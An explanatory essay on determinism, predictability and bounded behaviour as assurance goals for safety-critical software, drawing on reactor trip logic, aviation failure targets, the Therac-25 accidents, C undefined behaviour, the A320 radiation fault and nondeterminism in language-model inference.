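# Determinism and predictability as assurance goals for software in high-risk systems

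## High-risk systems and the evidence their software needs

Engineers look for determinism and predictability in software whose failure could injure or kill people. A program is deterministic if a given starting state and sequence of inputs allow only one behaviour. It is predictable to the extent that engineers can work out how it will behave before they run it. Airliners, nuclear plants, railways and hospitals depend on such software, and the regulators who license it have long wanted more than a record of passed tests. Each passed test covers only one case, and people's safety also depends on the cases nobody thought to try.

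Some software has only a minor effect on safety. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a Gresham College lecture, Thomas (2017) calls a kitchen oven's temperature controller "safety-related" and reserves "safety-critical" for systems with much higher risk, such as the interlocks between railway signals and points. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) classes aircraft flight control, nuclear shutdown and medical devices as high-risk.

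These systems are dangerous in different ways. Flight-control computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces throughout the flight. They cannot switch themselves off when something looks wrong, because an aircraft in the air has no safe alternative to working controls. A reactor shutdown system sits idle for most of its life, but it must stop the chain reaction when the plant leaves its limits. When readings are unclear, it can safely shut the reactor down, though the owner loses a day's electricity. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, falls between the two. Too much of an opioid can stop the patient's breathing, but a pump that halts at the first odd reading could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug being infused.

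Safety and reliability are different properties. A reactor that shuts down every week for no reason is safe but unreliable. The opposite case is worse. Rushby (1994) points out in *Critical System Properties* that a perfectly reliable system can still be unsafe if it delivers a wrongly specified service.

### A reactor trip and the basic vocabulary

A toy version of the reactor shutdown, or "trip", is enough to fix the terms, and it is small enough to test and to prove things about. The software reads three signals, each either true or false. *Manual* is true when an operator presses the shutdown button, *hot* when the coolant temperature is above its limit, and *low flow* when too little coolant is moving through the core. The rule is:

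> trip = manual OR (hot AND low flow)

The button fires the trip regardless of the other signals. Neither heat nor low flow alone fires it. Real protection programs watch more variables, but those Rushby describes have the same form. They mark each variable that has passed its set point and shut the reactor down on certain combinations.

A *hazard* is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. Here it is a core that makes heat faster than the coolant carries it away. Engineers work on hazards rather than directly on accidents because an accident usually also depends on bad luck that the system does not control. In Rushby's example of air traffic control, the accident is a mid-air collision, which depends partly on how alert the pilots are. The hazard is two aircraft closer together than the permitted distance, which controllers can do something about. *Risk* combines how likely the hazard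 is to end in an accident with how bad the accident would be.

A *requirement* describes what the system must bring about in the world, such as stopping the chain reaction before the fuel overheats. A *specification* describes what the software must do, precisely enough that someone can check the software against it. For example, it must send the trip signal within a set number of milliseconds whenever the rule is true. Bloomfield and Rushby credit the computer scientist Michael Jackson with the insight behind this distinction. Getting from the requirement to the specification depends on assumptions about the world, such as that the thermometers read correctly and that the control rods fall when the signal arrives. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that finding and stating such assumptions is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job.

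*Verification* is checking one written or built thing against another, such as a program against its specification, and in principle people can do it with perfect accuracy. *Validation* is checking whether the requirements would keep people safe, which no calculation can settle completely because someone may not have thought of a hazard.

A program can be dangerous even when the rule it implements is correct. Rushby retells an example from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of software safety. The obvious way to program the comparisons is to start with every variable marked "not tripped" and check them one by one. If the program stalls halfway, the unchecked variables stay marked "not tripped" and the reactor may keep running. The safer design starts with every variable marked "tripped" and clears each one only after finding it within limits, so a stall causes a needless shutdown instead.

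*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system has a required property. An *assurance case* is the document that sets out the evidence and argument. It has a main claim (the trip system will shut the reactor down when it must), smaller claims that support it, and evidence for these claims, such as test records, proofs and measurements of how fast the control rods fall. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, trace the idea to the "safety case", which covers only safety, while an assurance case can also cover security or performance.

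### Worn parts and wrong designs

Safety engineering developed around pipes, valves and relays. These parts corrode, stick and wear out, and engineers call the resulting breakdowns *random hardware failures*. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but an engineer with records from thousands of valves can estimate the failure rate, calculate its effect on the plant, and fit a second valve where one is not enough.

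Suppose instead that a programmer writes the trip rule with OR where AND should be. This is a *systematic fault*, a mistake in requirements, design or code that takes effect whenever its triggering conditions occur. The mistake is present from the first day in every copy of the program. Replacing the circuit board does not help, and neither does adding a second computer with the same program, since both will give the same wrong answer at the same moment. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, note that a replicated systematic fault produces a "common-cause" failure, one that takes out several channels together. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014) gives the official definition, a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can remove.

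According to Thomas, safety engineers used to leave systematic failures out of their calculations because they assumed good engineering practice would eliminate them. Software made that assumption hard to defend. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, recalls the doubts when programmable controllers began to replace relays in the 1980s. Engineers could see how a relay circuit worked, but software was harder to check and easy to change (and so to break), and a fault could stay hidden for years until particular operating conditions triggered it.

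Thomas argues persuasively that software has a probability of failure, because inputs reach the program in an unpredictable order and so its failures are unpredictable too. Any failure rate for software therefore describes the program together with its surroundings. Some engineers conclude instead that software has no probability of failure, since each bug either triggers or does not, but Thomas thinks they are wrong.

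### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known target in the field is that a catastrophic failure in an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. "Catastrophic" here means several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, includes the history of this target. The derivation is rougher than the number's fame might suggest.

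It began with Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left systems a budget of one accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to see whether the total stayed within the budget proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

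> 10⁻⁶ per hour × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Other derivations give the same figure. Thomas repeats one that starts from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If none of a hundred possible catastrophes is to happen in that time, each needs a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the official wording, that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. They put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes each.

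The routes are not very consistent with each other. A fleet of Bloomfield and Rushby's size flies between 150 million and 1.5 billion hours. If it had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each using its full allowance, it would have between 15 and 150 catastrophes. This allowance is best read as a convention that has worked. The FAA calls it neither a goal nor an expectation for accident rates, and has kept it because aircraft designed under the whole body of guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

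Under that guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The probability limits are looser for less severe outcomes, at 10⁻⁷ per hour for "hazardous" failures (a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can no longer cope) and 10⁻⁵ per hour for "major" ones.

For mistakes in complex systems, the FAA uses "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. It does not ask manufacturers to show that a program contains mistakes at a rate below 10⁻⁹, which is too low for any feasible amount of testing to measure. The probabilities apply to causes that engineers can treat statistically. The FAA defines a coding mistake as an "error", which can cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

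### Hours, demands and integrity levels

A failure rate per hour suits flight control, which runs continuously. It is a poor measure for a reactor trip system, which can be broken for months without harming anyone if no trip is needed in that time. Engineers therefore state the probability that the system will fail when it is needed, called the *probability of failure on demand*. For the primary protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, Thomas gives the required figure as 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands.

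That figure is a probability of failure per demand, while the aviation figure is a rate per hour, so the factor of a million between them overstates the difference. If a plant needs its trip once a year and the trip fails once in a thousand demands, the plant goes unprotected about once in a thousand years. That is roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour, still a hundred times the aviation figure. Thomas quotes the international position of nuclear regulators, which is to treat claims below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system "with extreme caution".

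Industries turn such targets into *integrity levels*, grades that set how much assurance software needs based on the harm its failure could cause. DO-178C is the standard for airborne software, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* accepts it as a way to show compliance. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems across industry, and other standards adapt it to particular sectors. IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998, and its second edition, from 2010, is current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists a third edition as expected in early 2027.

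The table lists both sets of levels, strictest first. The per-demand figures for the safety integrity levels (SILs) come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). Levels in the same row are not necessarily equivalent.

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a software failure | IEC 61508 level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
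| A | Catastrophic | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| B | Hazardous | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| D | Minor | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| E | None | (none) | | |

IEC 61508 applies the per-demand column to functions that the plant needs at most once a year, and the per-hour column to the rest. A trip that fails once in a thousand demands is therefore on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

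Severity alone determines a DO-178C level, and the level determines the work required. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools for avionics, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B and 62 at C. The levels differ more in how much independent checking they require. At level A, 33 of the objectives call for someone independent of the developer, compared with 8 at level C. An IEC 61508 level does include a numerical target, but it applies mostly to the hardware. Lundteigen notes that reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults, so developers have to keep those faults negligible through the way they specify, write and check the software. In both standards, the evidence about software is therefore largely about how people made it.

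### The overarching properties

In December 2015 the FAA brought together specialists from industry and government to boil the existing objectives down to a few statements about the finished product. They settled on three "overarching properties", which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains for NASA:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, measured against what its users, the safety assessment and the regulations need.
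- Correctness: the product does what that record describes, under all the operating conditions that people can foresee.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway present these three as a new wording of old principles. Holloway says that nobody has yet conclusively demonstrated the assumption that the three are enough. The 2019 document is not official guidance.

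In the reactor trip, intent fails if the rule is incomplete because the engineers overlooked another way for the core to overheat, such as a loss of pressure. Correctness fails if the programmer swaps AND and OR. Innocuity is the easiest to forget, because the problem is in code that nobody specified. Bloomfield and Rushby mention software libraries, where a project that needs a few trigonometric functions installs the whole package. A leftover logging routine in the trip computer could do nothing for years and then tie up the processor while the temperature is rising.

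## What determinism, predictability and bounded behaviour mean

Determinism, predictability and bounded behaviour are three separate properties. Engineers often use "deterministic" and "predictable" as synonyms, and many assume that software with either property will also stay within safe limits. However, a program can be deterministic even if nobody can say in advance what it will do, and one that behaves differently on every run can still always stay within safe limits.

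### One behaviour for each starting state and input

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, build their definition up from single instructions. Take the instruction that adds one to a variable x. If x held the value A before, it holds A + 1 afterwards, which computer scientists write as

> {x = A} x ← x + 1 {x = A + 1}

The braces describe the memory before and after. The description must also say that every other variable keeps its value, because otherwise the rest of the memory would be unspecified. If every instruction in a program has a description like this, the starting contents of memory and the sequence of inputs determine everything that follows. Ladkin and colleagues call such a program "nominally deterministic". The definition also covers programs that run until someone switches them off, such as flight-control software. At any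 moment, the memory must follow from its starting contents and the inputs so far. The survey *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) applies the same idea to a single step, in which the current state and input determine the next state.

The word "nominally" is there because a real installation has to meet further conditions. Ladkin and colleagues list hardware without intermittent faults, software without race conditions (where the result depends on which of two activities finishes first), and connected systems that are themselves deterministic, which rules out clocks. They also require that the system have no persistent memory, such as a database. That seems too strict, because their definition already includes the starting state, and the contents of a database are part of that state. The condition makes sense for someone who controls the inputs but not the stored data, because the same query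 can return different answers at different times.

Whether a program is deterministic therefore depends on what people count as its input. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, treats determinism as a property of models, such as a program text, a circuit diagram or a set of equations, and not of physical systems. In Lee's account, whether a model is deterministic depends on how someone defines its inputs and behaviour, and defining the behaviour means choosing an observer.

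As a rule about three true-or-false signals, the reactor trip has eight possible inputs and one correct answer for each. Suppose the trip computer reads the temperature signal, reads the flow signal a few milliseconds later, and repeats this cycle twenty times a second. If the coolant overheats and the flow drops at almost the same instant, the trip signal may go out in this cycle or the next, depending on when in the cycle the changes occurred. The program is nondeterministic if its input is described only as "hot and low flow became true", because that input allows both behaviours. Adding the exact times of the changes and of each reading to the description makes it deterministic. An observer who checks only whether the reactor shut down sees the same behaviour in either case.

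Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asks whether the input to a running program includes the time at which data arrives. If it does, even a simple program can be a nondeterministic model of the computer, because the program's text does not specify how long each instruction takes.

*The Epistemology of Nondeterminism* (2018) instead defines a process as deterministic if an agent could work out beforehand everything the agent could learn afterwards. A database query is then deterministic for someone who can look up the entry first, but generating a random digit is not. This definition is coherent but merges determinism with predictability. Safety engineers have good reason to keep the two separate, because a fault can be repeatable even if nobody predicted it.

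### Predictability and how to measure it

Calling a program "predictable" is incomplete on its own. In *A Template for Predictability Definitions with Supporting Evidence*, Grund, Reineke and Wilhelm (2011) say that a definition of predictability should specify the property to be predicted, the sources of uncertainty, and a measure of the prediction's quality.

Running time is the standard example. The uncertainty comes from the input and from the state of the hardware when the program starts, such as what its cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) happens to contain. The measure is the shortest possible running time divided by the longest. Kirner and Puschner, in *Time-Predictable Computing*, give the formula, which they credit to Grund. If T(q, i) is the running time from hardware state q on input i, then

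> predictability = min T(q₁, i₁) / T(q₂, i₂) = shortest time / longest time

where the minimum is over every pair of states and every pair of inputs. A program that takes between 2 and 5 milliseconds scores 2/5, or 0.4. A program that always takes the same time scores 1.

Grund also splits the ratio by cause. Suppose the trip program has these running times:

| | Normal readings | Abnormal readings |
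|---|---|---|
| Useful data already in the cache | 2 ms | 4 ms |
| Cache empty | 2.5 ms | 5 ms |

Changing only the cache gives a ratio of 0.8 (2/2.5 or 4/5), while changing only the readings gives 0.5 (2/4 or 2.5/5), so most of the variation comes from the readings. An engineer who wanted steadier timing would gain more from rewriting the code so that all readings follow the same path than from buying a processor without a cache.

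A program that takes exactly one microsecond per record, on anything from one to a thousand records, scores 0.001 on this ratio, even though anyone who knows the number of records can predict its running time perfectly. A trip program that always takes ten seconds scores a perfect 1 but would be too slow to be useful in an emergency.

The true shortest and longest times are also hard to find. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* states that measurements generally overestimate the shortest time and underestimate the longest, so a measured ratio tends to be too high. A tester who never combined abnormal readings with an empty cache would see times from 2 to 4 milliseconds and report a ratio of 0.5.

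Kirner and Puschner prefer a measure with two parts. *Stability* is the ratio above. *Analysability* reflects how much work it takes to calculate the running time and how close the result comes to the true one. When only meeting a deadline matters, they drop stability and look only at how far the calculated upper limit lies above the true longest time. On this view, a program can become more predictable without being changed if someone invents a better method of analysis. This fits the ordinary meaning of predictability, which is the degree to which people can work out a property of the program's behaviour before it runs. That depends partly on the people and their tools.

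### Four small programs

*Predictability* (2018), a web page on real-time computing, criticises engineers who treat "predictable" and "deterministic" as synonyms, but puts determinism at the top of the scale of predictability. A counterexample is the pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random although a fixed rule produces it. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, it always produces 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on, which is easy to predict by hand. Serious generators use far larger numbers and more elaborate rules, and Ladkin and colleagues note that no reasonable amount of computing could predict the output of some of them. These programs are still deterministic, which is useful because a tester can rerun them and get the same numbers.

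The toy generator also shows why Grund and colleagues ask which property someone wants to predict. Someone who could not work out the next number would still know that it lies between 0 and 15. This is *bounded behaviour*, which means that someone has shown the behaviour stays within stated limits, whether or not anyone knows exactly what it will be. The limits have to hold across the program's *behavioural range*, which is everything it can do over all the inputs, states and timings it may meet.

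The second program is a loop that Ladkin and colleagues use to bring in chaos, which is extreme sensitivity to small differences. A well-known version, from the biologist Robert May, repeats the step

> x ← 4x(1 − x)

From 0.534, x goes to about 0.995, then 0.018, 0.072 and 0.268. After a very large number of rounds, the program outputs 1 if x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a small error in x roughly doubles each round, on average, and computers usually keep only about sixteen significant digits. After some fifty rounds, the rounding error is as large as x itself. The same machine running the same program will always give the same answer, but nobody has a practical way to know that answer without running the loop, and it may differ from the mathematically correct one. The bounds are still easy to find. In exact arithmetic, if x starts between 0 and 1 it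 stays there, and the final output can only be 0 or 1.

Ladkin and colleagues, like Thomas in his lecture, defend the use of probability for deterministic software. They compare the software to a thrown die. Physics determines how the die lands, and a computer with a good video of the release could calculate the result, but a gambler without the video is still right to bet according to the odds.

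Suppose the third program waits between 1 and 5 milliseconds before sending its output, and a device that measures electrical noise chooses the wait. The program is nondeterministic, because the same starting state and inputs allow many behaviours. The ratio of its shortest time to its longest is only 0.2. But if the system needs the output within 10 milliseconds, and the program's other work takes less than 1 millisecond, it always meets the deadline.

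The fourth program adds one line to a log every second and never deletes any. It is deterministic, and anyone can predict the size of the log at any moment. But its memory use has no upper limit, so it eventually uses all the memory available. If the trip calculation shares that memory, the reactor may lose its protection on a date that an engineer could have predicted.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation-therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Ladkin and colleagues use it as their example of a race condition.

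In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published an investigation of the accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The machine could treat a patient with an electron beam or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to make X-rays. One part of its software handled the operator's typing while another set up the machine. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, saw that the prescription was for electrons, and went back and changed it to "e". The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, the set-up routine missed it, leaving the beam at X-ray strength without the target in its path.

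The fault was hard to reproduce because people thought of the input as a list of keystrokes and overlooked their timing. The same keys pressed more slowly gave a correct treatment. The operator typed quickly after long practice, while an engineer trying to recreate the problem would type carefully. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the error, and the hospital put the machine back into use. In April, a second patient in Tyler received an overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then retraced the operator's steps, found that the malfunction depended on typing speed, and learned to produce it at will.

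*Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016), a set of Carnegie Mellon University training slides, separates actual from apparent nondeterminism. The nondeterminism of the Therac-25 fault was largely apparent. The fault was systematic and took effect whenever someone made that correction quickly enough, but it looked random because the descriptions of the input left out timing.

A different timing fault led to another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program added one to a counter each time it repeated a set-up check, and it checked the position of a machine part only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the position check. A tester repeating the same steps might have seen this only about once in 256 attempts, and could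 reasonably have judged the software reliable.

The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Tyler machine, a race condition. Unlike the Tyler machine, it also had separate electrical and mechanical protection that limited the dose regardless of what the software did. When the fault occurred on a Therac-20, the machine blew a fuse and the patient received no overdose.

Timing faults remain a problem wherever several activities run at once. Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* that actors, a popular way to structure concurrent programs, allow nondeterminism unless designers constrain how they interact. This nondeterminism makes the programs harder to test rigorously.

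### Gaps in the C language

Much safety-related software is written in C, but the C standard does not give a meaning to every statement that looks valid. Ladkin and colleagues call such statements "compiler dependent", because the result depends on which compiler translates the program into machine code. The standard has several categories, including "implementation-defined" behaviour, for which each compiler's makers must choose and document a meaning, and "undefined" behaviour, for which the standard imposes no requirements.

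Adding one to the largest ordinary signed integer is undefined. On most current machines that integer is 2,147,483,647, and many programmers expect the sum to wrap round to a large negative number. A programmer might therefore check for overflow with a test such as "if x + 1 is less than x, stop". But the standard allows compiler writers to ignore cases where the sum overflows. In all other cases x + 1 is greater than x, so the test is always false and the compiler may delete it. The test can therefore work in a trial build compiled without optimisation but be missing from the optimised final build.

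This has happened in Linux. In 2009 developers found a network driver that used a pointer (a memory address) before checking whether it was valid. Using an invalid pointer is undefined behaviour, so the compiler had removed the check as redundant, and attackers could exploit its absence.

Lee's point about models applies here, because each compiled program may be deterministic even though the C text allows several different programs. An engineer who assumes a meaning that the standard does not guarantee may reason carefully from the text and still reach conclusions about a different program from the one on the aircraft. Some undefined operations, such as reading a variable before it has been given a value, are worse because their results can change from run to run.

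Ladkin and colleagues describe two ways to make program text deterministic. Teams can write in a restricted part of the language where the standard fully defines the meaning of every statement, or they can add a document that defines what the standard leaves open. Commercial toolsets help enforce both. The processor must still execute the program faithfully.

### Corrupted data in the Airbus A320

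On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, and more than a dozen people needed hospital care. On 28 November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, and called for immediate changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. The weakness was in a computer that turns the pilots' commands into movements of the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Most of the aircraft had to go back to an earlier version of the software, and a smaller number needed different hardware.

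Engineers have known for decades that a particle passing through a chip can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse, without damaging the chip. Lee calls this a "soft error" and uses it to show the limits of deterministic models. The program text still allows only one behaviour for each state and input, but the particle has changed the state in a way the text does not describe.

Lee considers a model in which memory could change arbitrarily between any two operations. An engineer could prove almost nothing under this model, because every variable could hold any value at any time. In practice, designers assume more limited faults, such as one wrong bit at a time, and add memory that corrects single errors or a second computer that checks the first. The A320 remedy suggests that software design matters too, because the earlier version ran on the same computers in the same flight conditions,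 and Airbus and the regulators accepted it as safe.

Lee does not see such events as a reason to abandon determinism. Chip designers have made digital circuits match their deterministic models so closely that the circuits repeat the same logical operation billions of times a second for years. That reliability makes the remaining failures easy to forget, but a fleet of thousands of aircraft flies enough hours for them to occur.

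### Language models at temperature zero

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but for years users have found that it often does not.

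Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Once two texts differ by a token, the model chooses each later token based on different preceding text, so the texts drift further apart.

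The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because the computer rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then adds these and rounds 1008 to 1010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order can still change the last few.

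The order in which a chip adds numbers changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a batch holds a single request, the software splits the sum between two parts of the chip, which each add a pair. When it holds four requests, there is enough work to occupy the chip without splitting the sum, and one part adds all four numbers from left to right. Many people had blamed the chips for adding numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finished, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the explanation. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results.

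Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic, because it produces exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests. But an individual user cannot see or control the other requests, so to that user the system is nondeterministic. This is a good example of Lee's argument, because whether the same machine is deterministic depends on what the observer counts as input.

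The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The change also made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they reduced the overhead to about 34%.

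Other measurements are less encouraging. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. Adding one request that needed a deterministic answer forced the whole batch onto slower calculations, and output fell to about 415. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may explain why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. The paper's method generates tokens with the faster calculations, checks them with a deterministic calculation, and rolls back when the results differ.

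Zhao and colleagues found that the slower calculations cut a server's output by as much as 74%. Their alternative, CoRun, processes each user's prompt separately. When generating answers, it fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the standard fast calculations always add numbers in the same order. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more output than the slower calculations did. It suits busy servers, because with only a few users most of the computation is spent on dummy entries.

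Zhao and colleagues state openly that CoRun's guarantee covers only the same model on the same hardware and software, so a new chip or a software update can change the answers. Their experiment was quite weak. They compared 32 prompts on each of three models and generated at most eight tokens per prompt, while the Feynman answers did not diverge until the 103rd token. Most of the confidence has to come from their proof, which shows that if two runs agree up to one token, they will also agree on the next. The proof assumes that the individual calculations behave as the team believes they do.

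Answers can also diverge when a server reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning, because this changes how many tokens it processes in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found this even when sending every request alone, one after another, so that no other user could affect the results. SGLang's developers ran their speed tests with this reuse switched off, so the 34% does not include the slowdown from making reuse deterministic as well.

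Fixing the "seed", the starting number of the pseudo-random generator that makes the choices at higher temperatures, controls only those choices and does not remove the rounding differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. These differences can matter in practice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, cites experiments in which a model's accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

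### What determinism buys

A deterministic program that passes a test will pass it again whenever the state and inputs are the same, so one run per case is enough. Without determinism, the tester has to repeat each case. Eight of the 1,000 Feynman answers contained "New York City" at the point where the answers diverged. A tester would need about 373 runs of that prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing this variant at least once, because 0.992 to the power of 373 is about 0.05. Finding an equally rare dangerous answer with the same probability would take as many runs.

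Lee notes that a deterministic model has one correct behaviour for given inputs, so a tester can compare the built system's behaviour with the model's. If the model allows many behaviours, the tester needs a way to decide whether an unexpected result is one of them.

Programmers also value determinism because it lets them replay failures. If they record the inputs to a deterministic component, they can run the same sequence again after a failure, stop at any step and look at the memory. They can then change one line and see whether the failure disappears. *Deterministic Components for Distributed Systems*, an ACCU article for programmers, adds that recorded inputs make good automatic tests for later versions, and that a second copy of the component can take over quickly if the first one fails. According to the article, a whole system spread over several computers probably won't be deterministic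 even if all its parts are. The parts are still much easier to debug. At Tyler, a timed recording of the keystrokes could have revealed the fault after the first accident.

None of this shows that the behaviour is safe. If a programmer writes the reactor rule with AND and OR swapped, the computer will fail to trip the reactor in the same situations every time, and a replay will reproduce the failure. A language model with fully deterministic software can give the same dangerous advice to everyone who types the same question, and may answer a slightly different question in a completely different way.

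A safe limit doesn't require determinism either. To show that a program stays within a limit, an engineer has to show that every behaviour it allows is within that limit, however many behaviours each input can produce. The program with the random wait meets its deadline, and the Therac-20's protection held whichever part of the software finished first. Sometimes it even helps if the model allows more behaviours than the real system has. Lee observes that a nondeterministic model can describe a whole family of behaviours and so be much smaller than a deterministic one. Automatic tools can then sometimes prove a safety property of the small model when the deterministic version is too large. An engineer could replace the exact timing of the trip program with "each cycle takes between 2 and 5 milliseconds" and prove that the signal always goes out in time, without knowing what the cache contains.

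Determinism reduces the work of assurance because it leaves only one behaviour to examine for each combination of starting state and inputs. It does not reduce the number of combinations.

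## The argument for knowing everything the software can do

Nobody can try every combination of state and input that a flight-control program may meet. Many safety engineers argue that they must still account for all of them before the aircraft carries passengers. Their argument has four premises:

1. A failure would do such grave harm that people can accept only a tiny failure rate.
2. Software fails through systematic faults, and correct behaviour on one input does not entitle anyone to assume correct behaviour on the next.
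3. Observation alone cannot establish such a low rate.
4. Confidence must therefore rest on reasons, and the reasons must come from understanding how the software behaves.

The argument took shape when computers began to take over the shutdown of nuclear reactors. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) described the methods for testing whether software is reliable and trustworthy as among the most controversial issues of the time. David Parnas was advising Canada's nuclear regulator on the shutdown software of the Darlington power station. *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* (Parnas, Asmis and Madey) outlines a way to design and document a program so that reviewers can systematically compare its behaviour with the engineering specifications. The regulator used many of these ideas in its own assessment.

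If confidence in software depends on reasons, a program that nobody can understand gives no grounds for confidence, however well it runs. Parnas draws this conclusion in lecture slides, where he advises that reviewers may reject software simply because they cannot understand its presentation.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's modern version of the argument, engineers must have "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how anyone can be sure that people did all this correctly. They are stricter in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), a paper for a conference on AI safety. There they write that showing a program meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works "in every circumstance", which they think is seldom feasible for behaviour learned from data.

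### A strong conclusion and a weaker one

"Knowing everything the software can do" can mean that engineers must know every action the software can take or, on a weaker reading, only that no action it can take is hazardous.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let B(s) be the set of actions the software might take in situation s, and H(s) the set of actions that would be hazardous in that situation. Doing nothing counts as an action, since a trip system that stays silent can be deadly. The strong conclusion requires engineers to know B(s) for every s. The weaker one requires them to know that

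> B(s) and H(s) have no action in common, for every situation s

Both conclusions cover every situation, but the weaker one allows engineers to remain ignorant of much of B(s). The premises support only the weaker conclusion, because they concern the harm that failures do and give no reason to care which of several harmless things a program does. Engineers may want to know for other reasons, such as finding bugs, but a program with a random delay that always meets its deadline satisfies the safety argument.

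How much engineers can leave unknown under the weaker conclusion depends on the system. For the reactor trip, the only hazardous action is failing to trip when the rule calls for it, so engineers could tolerate considerable uncertainty about when else the program trips. They can tolerate less with an infusion pump, because it can do harm by delivering too much or too little of a drug. For an airliner a few metres above the runway, the range of safe commands may be so narrow that proving the software stays within it is almost the same as predicting the command.

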